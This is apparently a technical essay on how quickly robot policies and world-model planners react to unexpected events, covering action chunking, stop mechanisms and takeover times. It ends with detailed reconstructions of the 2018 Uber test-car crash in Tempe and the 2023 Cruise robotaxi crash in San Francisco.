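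Parmar links this fault to the "hallucinated value hypothesis" and cites the 2020 paper *Hallucinating Value*. He credits it to Nan Jiang and colleagues, but Taher Jafferjee and colleagues wrote it. The paper describes a related fault in agents that learn partly from experience generated by their own model. Such an agent estimates the future reward from each state, called the state's value. If the model predicts a state that cannot occur, real experience never corrects that state's value, yet the agent uses that value to update the values of real states.

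Suppose a position near the table edge is worth 2, and the model wrongly predicts that it leads to an impossible state worth 10. An update that moves the first value halfway towards the second raises it to 6, so the agent starts to prefer the edge. V-JEPA 2-AC stores no such values and can go wrong only through its search. The 2020 paper was probably not the first to describe this second fault, since *Skill-JEPA* calls it a long-standing observation.

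### Parmar's experiment

To test the effect of a corrupted observation, Parmar built a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. He gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing about any environment. He slightly altered the first observation in the most damaging direction, then measured how far the network's internal state differed from its state in an undisturbed run. To put this error in scale, he divided it by the error that a fresh disturbance causes in a network without memory.

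The ratio was 2.26 at the first step, 1.01 at the second, 0.021 at the fifth and about 0.0001 at the tenth. By the fifth step, the original disturbance had about 2 per cent of the effect of a fresh one. In a variant with random elements in its state, the ratio started at 0.65 and fell more slowly.

This is weak evidence about long plans, because the network received a correct observation at every step after the first. A planner that predicts ten steps ahead gets no observations along the way. The experiment is closer to a robot recovering from one bad camera image. Small random weights also make old information fade, as in the top row of the table above. Parmar acknowledges the fading but argues that it doesn't show robustness, since planners rely on the early steps. If so, the result is at least as concerning for short plans as for long ones.

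He also tested DreamerV3, an established world-model agent, but used a debugging checkpoint with synthetic observations. The first-step ratio is 0.0262 in the text, but its mean in the figure is 0.0087. The error in the internal state is 1.45 in the text and 0.484 in the figure. Both values in the figure are one third of those in the text, as would happen if the figure averaged three runs and two of them had registered nothing. Either way, the disturbance shrank greatly at the first step.

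The effect on reward was tiny. Over 30 steps, the small network's total reward fell from −0.5056 to −0.5065, or less than 0.2 per cent. Yet the abstract of the second version of Parmar's survey mentions a "59.5% reward reduction". In the first version, that percentage is the fall in the amplification ratio, from 2.26 to 0.92, after he trained the network to resist such attacks. The new wording looks like a mistake, because it presents the benefit of a defence as a large loss of performance.

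Parmar's checklist for builders would not detect the weakness he reports. It requires a ratio below 5 at the tenth step, and his undefended network passes with a ratio almost 40,000 times smaller than that limit. The experiment does show that memory can carry a disturbance forward and that the size of the effect varies greatly between designs. Parmar warns against extrapolating from the small network to production systems.

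### Whether the models predict the effects of actions

A planner needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss this. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measured it in simulation. They changed an action slightly, recorded the true change in outcome $\Delta$, and compared it with the change $\hat\Delta$ that the model predicted:

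$$AP = \frac{\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

If a harder push moves a cube 2 cm further and the model predicts 1 cm further, the error is 0.5. The model can make this error even if it predicted the result of the original push perfectly.

Researchers took an existing planner, TD-MPC2, and retrained only its predictor on different sets of 100,000 interactions. One set contained expert demonstrations, and another contained similar demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both predictors were about equally good at predicting the state, but the one trained with noise predicted the effect of changed actions about 16 per cent more accurately when pushing a cube and about 48 per cent more accurately when inserting a peg. A model trained only on expert actions can therefore predict the state well but still give a planner poor predictions of what other actions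 would do.

Gaggar and colleagues ran the test on two simulated tasks. They could not run it on a physical robot because it requires returning the scene to exactly the same state. They also leave open how closely their measure is tied to successful planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) gives some evidence that the predictor affects success. On a set of robot-arm tasks, V-JEPA 2.1, a later model in Meta's series, succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts. With a different predictor but the same image features and scoring rule, the rate rose to 58.3 per cent. Slot-JEPA, which represents a scene as separate objects, succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts, still failing about one in seven.

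Realistic-looking predictions are no substitute for such tests. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a plausible predicted future does not show that the model responds correctly to actions or that it improves decisions. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), treats the match between simulated and physical reality as the distinctive question for regulation. A policy summary published by the Social Science Research Council states that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

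### What replanning can and cannot repair

Replanning stops errors from accumulating because each new plan starts from a measurement instead of a prediction. If the robot with the cup looks after every push, it finds the cup 10 cm from the edge after eight pushes and makes only a small final push. With an error of 1 cm per push and a margin of 8 cm, it could also make seven pushes between looks without knocking the cup off the edge.

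V-JEPA 2-AC also benefits from this. In one reaching task, the correct action was a 10 cm movement, but the planner's score was best at about 5 cm. An arm that moved once and stopped would have fallen well short. Because the robot looked again and kept moving, it came within 4 cm of the target in all the reaching examples that Assran and colleagues plotted.

The planner chooses the first action based on where the whole sequence is predicted to end, so an error twenty steps ahead can send the robot in the wrong direction even if it carries out only that first action. This usually does little damage if the action is small and reversible, because a later image may reveal the mistake while the robot still has room to turn back.

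The first action can also be irreversible. If V-JEPA 2-AC opens its gripper while holding a glass a metre above a stone floor, the glass lands in less than half a second, and the next plan is ready 16 seconds later. Faster computing would hardly help, because even if the planner detected the fall after 32 milliseconds, the robot would still have to catch the glass. The planning horizon here is one action, so the accident does not involve the long plans that Parmar warns about.

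Replanning also fails when the new image leads to the same error as the last one, as with the car that kept misclassifying an obstacle. A camera that cannot make out a clear glass against a white table will probably miss it in the next image too. The hand moves up to 13 cm per action, so it can knock the glass over before any image shows the mistake. A force sensor in the wrist could stop the arm at first contact because it doesn't depend on the camera.

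## A robot arm that executes actions in chunks

Many robot arms choose motions without searching over predicted futures. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy, for example, is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction, such as "put the plates in the sink", directly to motions. It does not predict the results of those motions, so a predicted collision cannot trigger a request for confirmation. Most of these policies output action chunks, which are short sequences of motions, and the arm executes much of each chunk before the policy processes another image.

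### Why policies output chunks

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced chunking to robot learning with a method called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). Two cheap arms trained with ACT learned tasks such as slotting a battery into a remote control. They learned most tasks from 50 human demonstrations.

When a policy imitates demonstrations, a small error puts the arm in a position that no demonstration covered, where the next error is likely to be larger. Executing actions in chunks reduces this drift because the policy makes fewer decisions. In an episode of 500 actions, chunks of 100 reduce the number of decisions from 500 to five. Chunks also help with pauses. If a demonstrator held still briefly before pressing down a lid, a policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long the arm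 has been still, so it may keep the arm there indefinitely.

In simulation, ACT's average success rate rose from 1 per cent with single actions to 44 per cent with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) doubt that chunking helps by reducing drift, because the arm cannot correct an error inside a chunk. They attribute the benefit to consistency over time, as in the example of the pause.

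ACT's network needed only about 10 milliseconds per computation, so it could have run at every step of a robot that takes 50 actions a second. Its successors are much larger. *π0* (2024), the first of a family of VLA policies from the company Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds on the robot's computer and 86 milliseconds over a wireless link, while each action lasts 20 milliseconds. It therefore executes 25 actions, or half a second of movement, between computations. On slower robots that take 20 actions a second, it executes 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds of movement. *π∗0.6* (2025) still outputs chunks at 50 actions a second. It also outputs a short text naming the current sub-task, which it updates less often than the actions.

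### How real-time chunking works

The simplest way to run such a policy is to execute part of a chunk, then stop the arm while computing the next one. The pauses slow the work and make the motion unlike the demonstrations. Computing the next chunk while the arm is still moving removes the pauses, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk might take the hand over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk, and averaging them could send the hand into the obstacle.

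Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with an algorithm called real-time chunking. Each chunk contains $H$ actions. A new computation starts every $s$ actions, where $s$ is called the execution horizon, and the arm executes $d$ actions while each computation runs. On their robot, $H$ was 50, $s$ was at least 25 and $d$ was about 6.

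After 25 actions, a background program takes the latest camera images and begins to compute a new chunk. It first estimates the delay as the longest of the last ten. If the estimate is six steps, the arm will execute six more actions from the old chunk in the meantime, so the algorithm freezes them as the start of the new chunk. The arm need not execute the old chunk's remaining 19 actions, so the algorithm uses them as a guide and lets the policy depart more freely from those further ahead. The last 25 actions of the new chunk have no counterpart in the old one. As soon as the computation finishes, the arm continues with the seventh action of the new chunk.

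The policy generates a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds. In each round, the algorithm pushes the estimate towards the old actions, with a weight $W_i$ for the action in position $i$, counting from zero. The weight is 1 for the frozen actions and 0 for the new ones at the end. In between it is

$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i=\frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

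| Actions in the new chunk | Treatment | Weight of the old action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | frozen, because the arm executes them during the computation | 1 |
| 7 to 25 | adjustable, with the old chunk as a guide | falls from 0.88 to about 0.001 |
| 26 to 50 | new | 0 |

The method comes from image editing, where a program fills in the missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest.

Delay limits the execution horizon from both sides:

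$$d \le s \le H-d .$$

The program runs one computation at a time, so it can start a new one at most once every $d$ steps. When it starts one, the old chunk must still hold at least $d$ actions, or the arm will run out of instructions. With a delay of six steps, the execution horizon $s$ can be anywhere from 6 to 44 steps. With a delay of 16 steps, it can only be from 16 to 34. If the delay exceeds 25 steps, which is half the chunk, no execution horizon meets both conditions.

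### Candles, cables and added delays

Black and colleagues tested the algorithm on two-armed robots with π0.5, a later member of the π0 family. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in both ends of an Ethernet cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a batch of mixed clothes and moving dishes into a sink. Each computation took about 109 milliseconds on the stationary robot and 139 on the mobile one. The researchers also ran trials with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay to simulate a larger network or a distant server.

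They compared real-time chunking with pausing the robot after every 25 actions, and with two versions of the averaging method that Zhao and colleagues used to smooth ACT's movements. The comparison took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. Its main measure was throughput, the proportion of the task completed divided by the time taken.

Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, although its lead was statistically significant only with the added delays. Its throughput did not fall as the delay grew, while the pausing robot's fell steadily. With either added delay, the averaging methods made the arms shake so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

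Lighting the candle was the only task in which the robot could not retry after a mistake, because striking a match can't be undone. Real-time chunking achieved a much better final score than the pausing robot on this task. In most of the other tasks, the pausing robot often reached a similar final score after more retries.

These trials measure how well a robot works when its computing is slow. None of the six tasks involved a person reaching into the workspace, so high throughput is not evidence that the robot would have responded quickly to one. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) explicitly distinguishes running in real time from responding quickly. A robot runs in real time if its next action is always ready, even if that action is based on an old image.

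### How far the gripper moves before it responds

A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at 50 actions per second. Suppose the robot executes 25 actions between camera pictures and takes 0.1 s to compute a new chunk. If a hand enters the workspace just after the camera takes a picture, the next picture comes 0.5 s later, and the first action based on it comes 0.1 s after that. The robot therefore does not respond to the hand for 0.6 s, during which a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.30 m.

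This is the worst case for that setting. If the hand appears just before a picture, the response can begin after 0.1 s, or 5 cm of movement. For a random moment, the average is 0.35 s and 17.5 cm. In general, with each action lasting $\Delta t$, the longest gap is

$$t_{\max} = (s+d)\,\Delta t .$$

Because $s$ cannot exceed $H-d$, the gap is never longer than the chunk, which lasts one second here. The gap is shortest when a new computation starts as soon as the last one ends. It is then twice the computing time, or 0.2 s, and the distance is 0.10 m. Adding 200 ms of delay while keeping 25 actions between observations raises the gap to 0.8 s and the distance to 0.40 m. The same kind of delay did not change the throughput of Black and colleagues' robot, so a developer who watched only throughput would not notice the longer gap.

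The pausing robot has a slightly longer gap, 0.7 s, but it stands still for 0.2 s of that time, so it travels only 0.25 m. Removing the pauses makes the robot more productive and lets it move 5 cm further before it responds.

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, equates the reaction time of real-time chunking with the computing time for one chunk, typically 50 to 70 milliseconds. That can hold only for an event just before an observation. With at least 25 actions between observations, the reaction to most events takes longer. Black and colleagues also measured 97 milliseconds for the network alone, which is above the review's typical range.

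The response may also begin weakly because the first adjustable action is still weighted 0.88 towards the old chunk. That weighting is useful when the old movement was sound, but not when it was taking the arm towards someone's fingers. Black and colleagues did not measure this effect for sudden obstacles.

Newer designs partly shorten the gap. In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) feed the robot's joint positions into the action computation every 40 milliseconds, while images and language go through a slower channel. The arm can quickly correct for a slipping object or unexpected contact, but its response to a hand that has not yet touched it still depends on the slower channel, because the hand appears only in the camera images. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead varies the execution horizon, cutting a chunk short when the network's internal links between the planned actions and the current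 image become diffuse. Its developers treat this as a sign that the later actions are no longer based on what the camera showed.

### Consistency against reactivity

A robot that computes quickly enough could execute only the first action of each chunk and then plan again, as model-predictive control does. But this can make a policy trained by imitation perform worse. If half the demonstrators reached for a cup with the left hand and half with the right, a policy that chooses again at every step may start with one hand, switch to the other and fail to reach the cup, whereas executing the whole chunk keeps the robot to one choice.

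Liu and colleagues first examined this trade-off with a toy task in which a demonstrator walks along a line of eleven positions and pauses in the middle. When every step succeeded, a policy that executed ten actions at a time reproduced the pauses exactly. When 40 per cent of forward steps failed at random, executing one action at a time worked best. When 20 per cent failed, executing five at a time worked best.

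The Bidirectional Decoding paper found the same pattern in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The experiment added increasing noise to the robot's actions and recorded how often it succeeded. The paper's method chooses a new chunk at every step, drawing many candidates and preferring those that resemble the previous choice.

| Noise level | Whole chunk before recomputing | One action at a time | One action at a time with Bidirectional Decoding |
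|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 48.9% | 54.4% |
| 1.0 | 26.9% | 38.3% | 45.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.0% | 29.5% | 31.7% |

Without noise, the policy that commits to more actions at a time has a success rate 15 percentage points higher than the policy that recomputes after each action. At the highest noise level, it succeeds less than half as often as the other policy. A developer who tunes a robot in a tidy laboratory therefore has good reason to choose a long execution horizon, and the drawback appears only where people and objects move unexpectedly.

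Bidirectional Decoding recovers part of the lost consistency but requires more computation. In a physical test in which someone pulled a cup along on a string, it succeeded at least twice as often as the other methods, over 20 attempts each. However, Black and colleagues found that on π0.5 it took 223 milliseconds per computation, compared with 97 for real-time chunking. The extra time partly offsets the benefit of reacting sooner.

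Robots can also fail after a change for reasons other than executing outdated actions. In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) ran ten policies in simulation and changed the scene during a task, for example by moving a block or shifting the camera. Every policy's success rate fell, by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. GR-1, which recomputes after every action, lost the most, while a policy that executes ten actions at a time lost only 4.6 points. After the target block moved, the gripper usually turned towards the new position within a few steps, even in runs that failed. The gripper passed through the block's old position in only 27 of 150 failed runs.

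When the camera image deteriorated mid-movement, a policy that executes 20 actions at a time sometimes benefited from older actions, because it had computed them from the clean image. The benchmark scores whether the robot finished its task, but not whether it hit someone's hand on the way, which could happen even if the gripper turns within a few steps.

### New instructions in mid-task

A person who sees the arm reach for the wrong object will probably tell it to do something else. In an exploratory part of his study, Pakdamansavoji revised the instruction while the arm was moving. Success was 9.4 points lower than when the arm had the revised instruction from the start. This was the only type of change that clearly reduced success across the policies as a group when it was made mid-movement. The estimate is rough (interval 3.6 to 16.4 points), and no single policy showed a significant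 effect.

Some robots cannot take in a correction during a task. *ω-0* (2026), a policy for humanoid robots, takes a new image after every eight actions, so it is fairly responsive to what the camera shows. But its software processes the text of the instruction only once, at the start of an episode, and reuses the result until the end, so a correction such as "no, the other cup" reaches the network only when a new episode begins.

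*SwitchVLA* (2025) accepts a new instruction at any time step. The network then estimates whether the arm is in contact with an object and either carries on, reverses the arm's previous actions or moves ahead to the new goal. If the arm is holding a cup when someone asks for the bowl, reversing could put the cup back where it was. Reversing the arm's movements cannot undo effects such as spilled coffee.

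*Premover* (2026) lets the robot start before the person has finished giving the instruction. Part of the network estimates when the words so far are enough to act on. This saves time if the rest of the sentence is predictable. In "pick up the knife, but only after I move my hand", however, the condition comes last, and the arm may already be carrying out a chunk when the person says it.

### A stop for the policy and a stop for the motors

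The most urgent new instruction is "stop", and *VITA-E* (2025) trains a network to obey it. The training data are recordings of robot movements with "Stop!" inserted at random points, and the network learns to respond with a marker that halts the current action. A person can then interrupt in ordinary speech, but the halt depends on the network recognising the command and producing the marker.

If the system handles a spoken stop command like any other input, the command waits for the next scheduled computation. In the example with 25 actions between observations, the arm could take up to 0.6 s to begin slowing down, plus any time for speech recognition. A designer can shorten the wait by starting a computation as soon as the word arrives and discarding the remaining actions. The stop then takes at least 0.1 s and still relies on the network driving the arm, which may be the part that has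 gone wrong.

A stop that acts directly on the motors does not need the policy network. In Zhao and colleagues' robot, the policy outputs target positions, and a separate controller inside each motor moves the joint towards them. A stop signal at this level can override every target left in the chunk. Certified emergency stops on industrial robots also work below the policy. If the arm brakes at 5 m/s², a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s stops within 2.5 cm, compared with up to 30 cm of travel before a stop sent through the policy takes effect.

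Neither kind of stop shortens the person's reaction time. If a person takes one second to notice the danger and press a button, the gripper travels 50 cm before the stop command is sent, so protecting a hand 20 cm away requires a slower arm or a sensor that triggers the stop.

Stopping is not always the safe choice for a robot arm, just as braking is not always safe for a car. If the arm is holding a cup, it makes sense for it to stay still, since cutting the power might drop the cup. But if the arm is pressing someone's hand against a table, it should release the pressure, and if it is holding a lit match, the match will keep burning after the arm stops.

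## The Uber test vehicle in Tempe, 2018

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Its operator, alone in the driver's seat, could override the software at any moment by braking or steering, but began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

The car was a Volvo XC90 with driving software that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing. It was following a mapped test route at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the speed limit, when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road from the left at a point with no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

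### The last six seconds

The software detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and usually assigned it a goal based on that class. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal of continuing along that lane. It predicted the object's path by combining this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

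Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history. If a woman walks towards the car's lane at 1.4 m/s, two measurements half a second apart show that she has moved 0.7 m sideways. But if the software reclassifies her between the two measurements, it discards the first and has only one position, with no evidence that she is moving.

This happened repeatedly in Tempe:

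| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | radar detects her |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | history lost |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary | history lost at each change |
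| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | history lost |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | steering around her is no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | operator steers |

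The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed slightly only because it was approaching a planned right turn. The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The sensors had tracked the woman for about four seconds before the software placed her even partly in the car's path. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough to predict her crossing, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured speed, after classifying the person consistently for a while. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people to cross in such places.

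### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression".

Uber worried about false alarms, in which the software would brake hard for a hazard that did not exist. The concern was reasonable for unfinished software, and the NTSB accepts that a brief delay could make technical sense. Needless hard braking can also cause crashes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, although the records do not show how many of these crashes followed a false alarm.

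The software's behavior after that second is harder to defend. If braking within its limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking within those limits could have made the impact less severe.

In such cases Uber relied on the operator, whom the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes as the "primary countermeasure". Uber instructed operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. They were supposed to recognise a real emergency and take over, but the software gave no alert when the suppression began. An operator who saw the pedestrian could not tell whether the car was about to brake or whether she had to.

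The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could also detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered them incompatible with Uber's system because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before it. When the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 variations, mostly because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed track with a dummy, and the same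 model of car either avoided it or slowed down considerably.

Without Volvo's system, the operator was the only independent check on the software. Earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 s without a break. At 20 m/s, a car travels 530 m in that time.

### When it was too late

The NTSB found that an attentive driver might have missed the woman when the radar first detected her, because the car was still finishing a curve. The car left the curve 3.9 s before impact, 74 m from the point of impact. She was then in clear view, and street lights lit her path. According to the NTSB, a driver then had 1.9 s to begin full braking, which puts the deadline 2 s before impact.

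That deadline seems too early. It is close to the 2.1 s that the car needed to come to a complete stop, but a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at its original speed. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². With the intervention-time condition from the first section, the time available from the end of the curve is

$$\frac{74}{20}-\frac{20}{2\times 9}\approx 2.6\ \text{s}.$$

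To stop completely before impact, the vehicle therefore had to start braking about 1.3 s beforehand, or slightly earlier because brakes take a moment to build up force. The alert sounded more than a second after that deadline.

The software's braking limits gave it much less time. Because it could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s³, it needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s within these limits takes about 42 m, so it had to start braking about 2.1 s before impact. At that point it still predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's lane.

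Action suppression alone therefore does not explain the death. If the software had started braking 1.2 s before impact but kept to its braking limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Full braking from the same moment would have nearly stopped the car. The slow build-up of braking probably mattered more than the one-second delay, and the poor prediction mattered more than either.

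The crash only partly fits Parmar's warning about long plans. Uber's software kept revising its plan, its predictions used explicit rules about goals, and no evidence suggests that it committed the car to a long harmful manoeuvre. The irreversible action was to keep driving at almost the same speed. The operator had at least two seconds in which she could have prevented the crash. But a confirmation step that relied on the software's own predictions would have come only 1.2 s before impact, which was too late.

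### How quickly people take over

Whether 2.6 s is enough time to take over depends on the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from a request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 s, with a standard deviation of 1.45 s and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Urgency made a large difference:

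| Condition | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver required to watch the road | 2.14 s |
| Highly urgent situation | 2.25 s |
| No request to take over | 2.40 s |
| All conditions | 2.72 s |
| Driver holding a device | 3.61 s |

The rows come from overlapping sets of experiments, so the differences between them may not be due to the condition alone. For example, drivers took over slightly faster on average in the experiments without a request, but when researchers compared the two conditions directly, drivers took over 0.58 s faster with a request.

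A driver who noticed the woman at the end of the curve and took 2.25 s to brake fully would have stopped about 7 m short of her. One who took 2.72 s would have reached her path at about 25 km/h, although she might have walked clear by then. A driver who took 3.61 s would have had almost no time to slow down. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe is therefore sound, but the margin for avoiding it was small.

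Individual drivers could also be much slower to take over than their group's average, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over but not how well. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer mean takeover time also tended to have a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82).

The experiments may also underestimate reaction times on the road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and simulator participants have good reason to expect that something will happen. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of takeover research, lists silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time, and the software in Tempe gave no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

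About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. That situation was probably less urgent, but if she had needed three seconds again, an alert would have had to sound more than four seconds before impact for her to stop in time. An alert at the start of the action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have been far too late. Volvo's warning at 2.5 seconds would probably also have been too late for a full stop, so automatic braking was the important part of Volvo's system.

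### Attention during long monitoring

All these calculations assume that the operator is watching the road. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 s before the crash and looked up about 1 s before it, too late to bring the car to a full stop. She had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her for the last 19 minutes.

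The operator chose to watch the phone, which Uber prohibited. But people are also worse at detecting a machine's failures when those failures are rare, so improving the automation can make its supervisor less reliable. The NTSB cites research on this problem, called automation complacency, in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and it had found the same problem in the grounding of a passenger ship. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

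Uber had also made the driver's task harder. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee in the passenger seat had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that work to the driver, partly so that it could run more test cars. A tablet simplified the recording, but the driver, now alone in the car, had to look away from the road to use it.

Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The true number was probably higher because the checks were so infrequent. Uber knew distraction was a problem among its operators but had no effective way to detect it during a drive.

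### Probable cause and changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

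In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique on his own website, Green objects to this ranking. He argues that so many uneventful drives made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and that investigators too readily blame the driver. His objection is convincing for ordinary lapses of attention, but less so for streaming a show. The distinction matters less to someone designing a safeguard, because a system that depends on one person's constant attention will fail in either case.

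Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with many changes, some of which Uber had planned earlier, according to the NTSB. The software now kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 s before the original time of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

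After Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a way to choose between conflicting brake commands, Volvo's warning and emergency braking systems stayed on. A second employee returned to the passenger seat. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a safety department and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift.

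Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing only at speeds up to 25 mph (11 m/s), on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The lower speed was a strong safeguard. With the woman 74 m ahead and the same brakes, an operator at 25 mph would have had about 6 s to start braking instead of 2.6 s.

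## The Cruise robotaxi's pullover manoeuvre, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 m) with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody on board. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which failed to brake, Cruise's car did further harm after it had stopped, through a manoeuvre meant to reduce the danger.

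Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response to the crash, and the engineering consultants Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two reports' timelines into one.

### Two drivers, two impacts

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 s and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

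| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | she leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | she lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
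| 0.23 | left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | pullover begins | rises to a maximum of 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 | software registers a fault and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| 8.8 | final stop | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

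Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software also predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking no later than 0.78 s before impact, when she landed in its lane. Exponent estimates that drivers usually take 2 to 3 s to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

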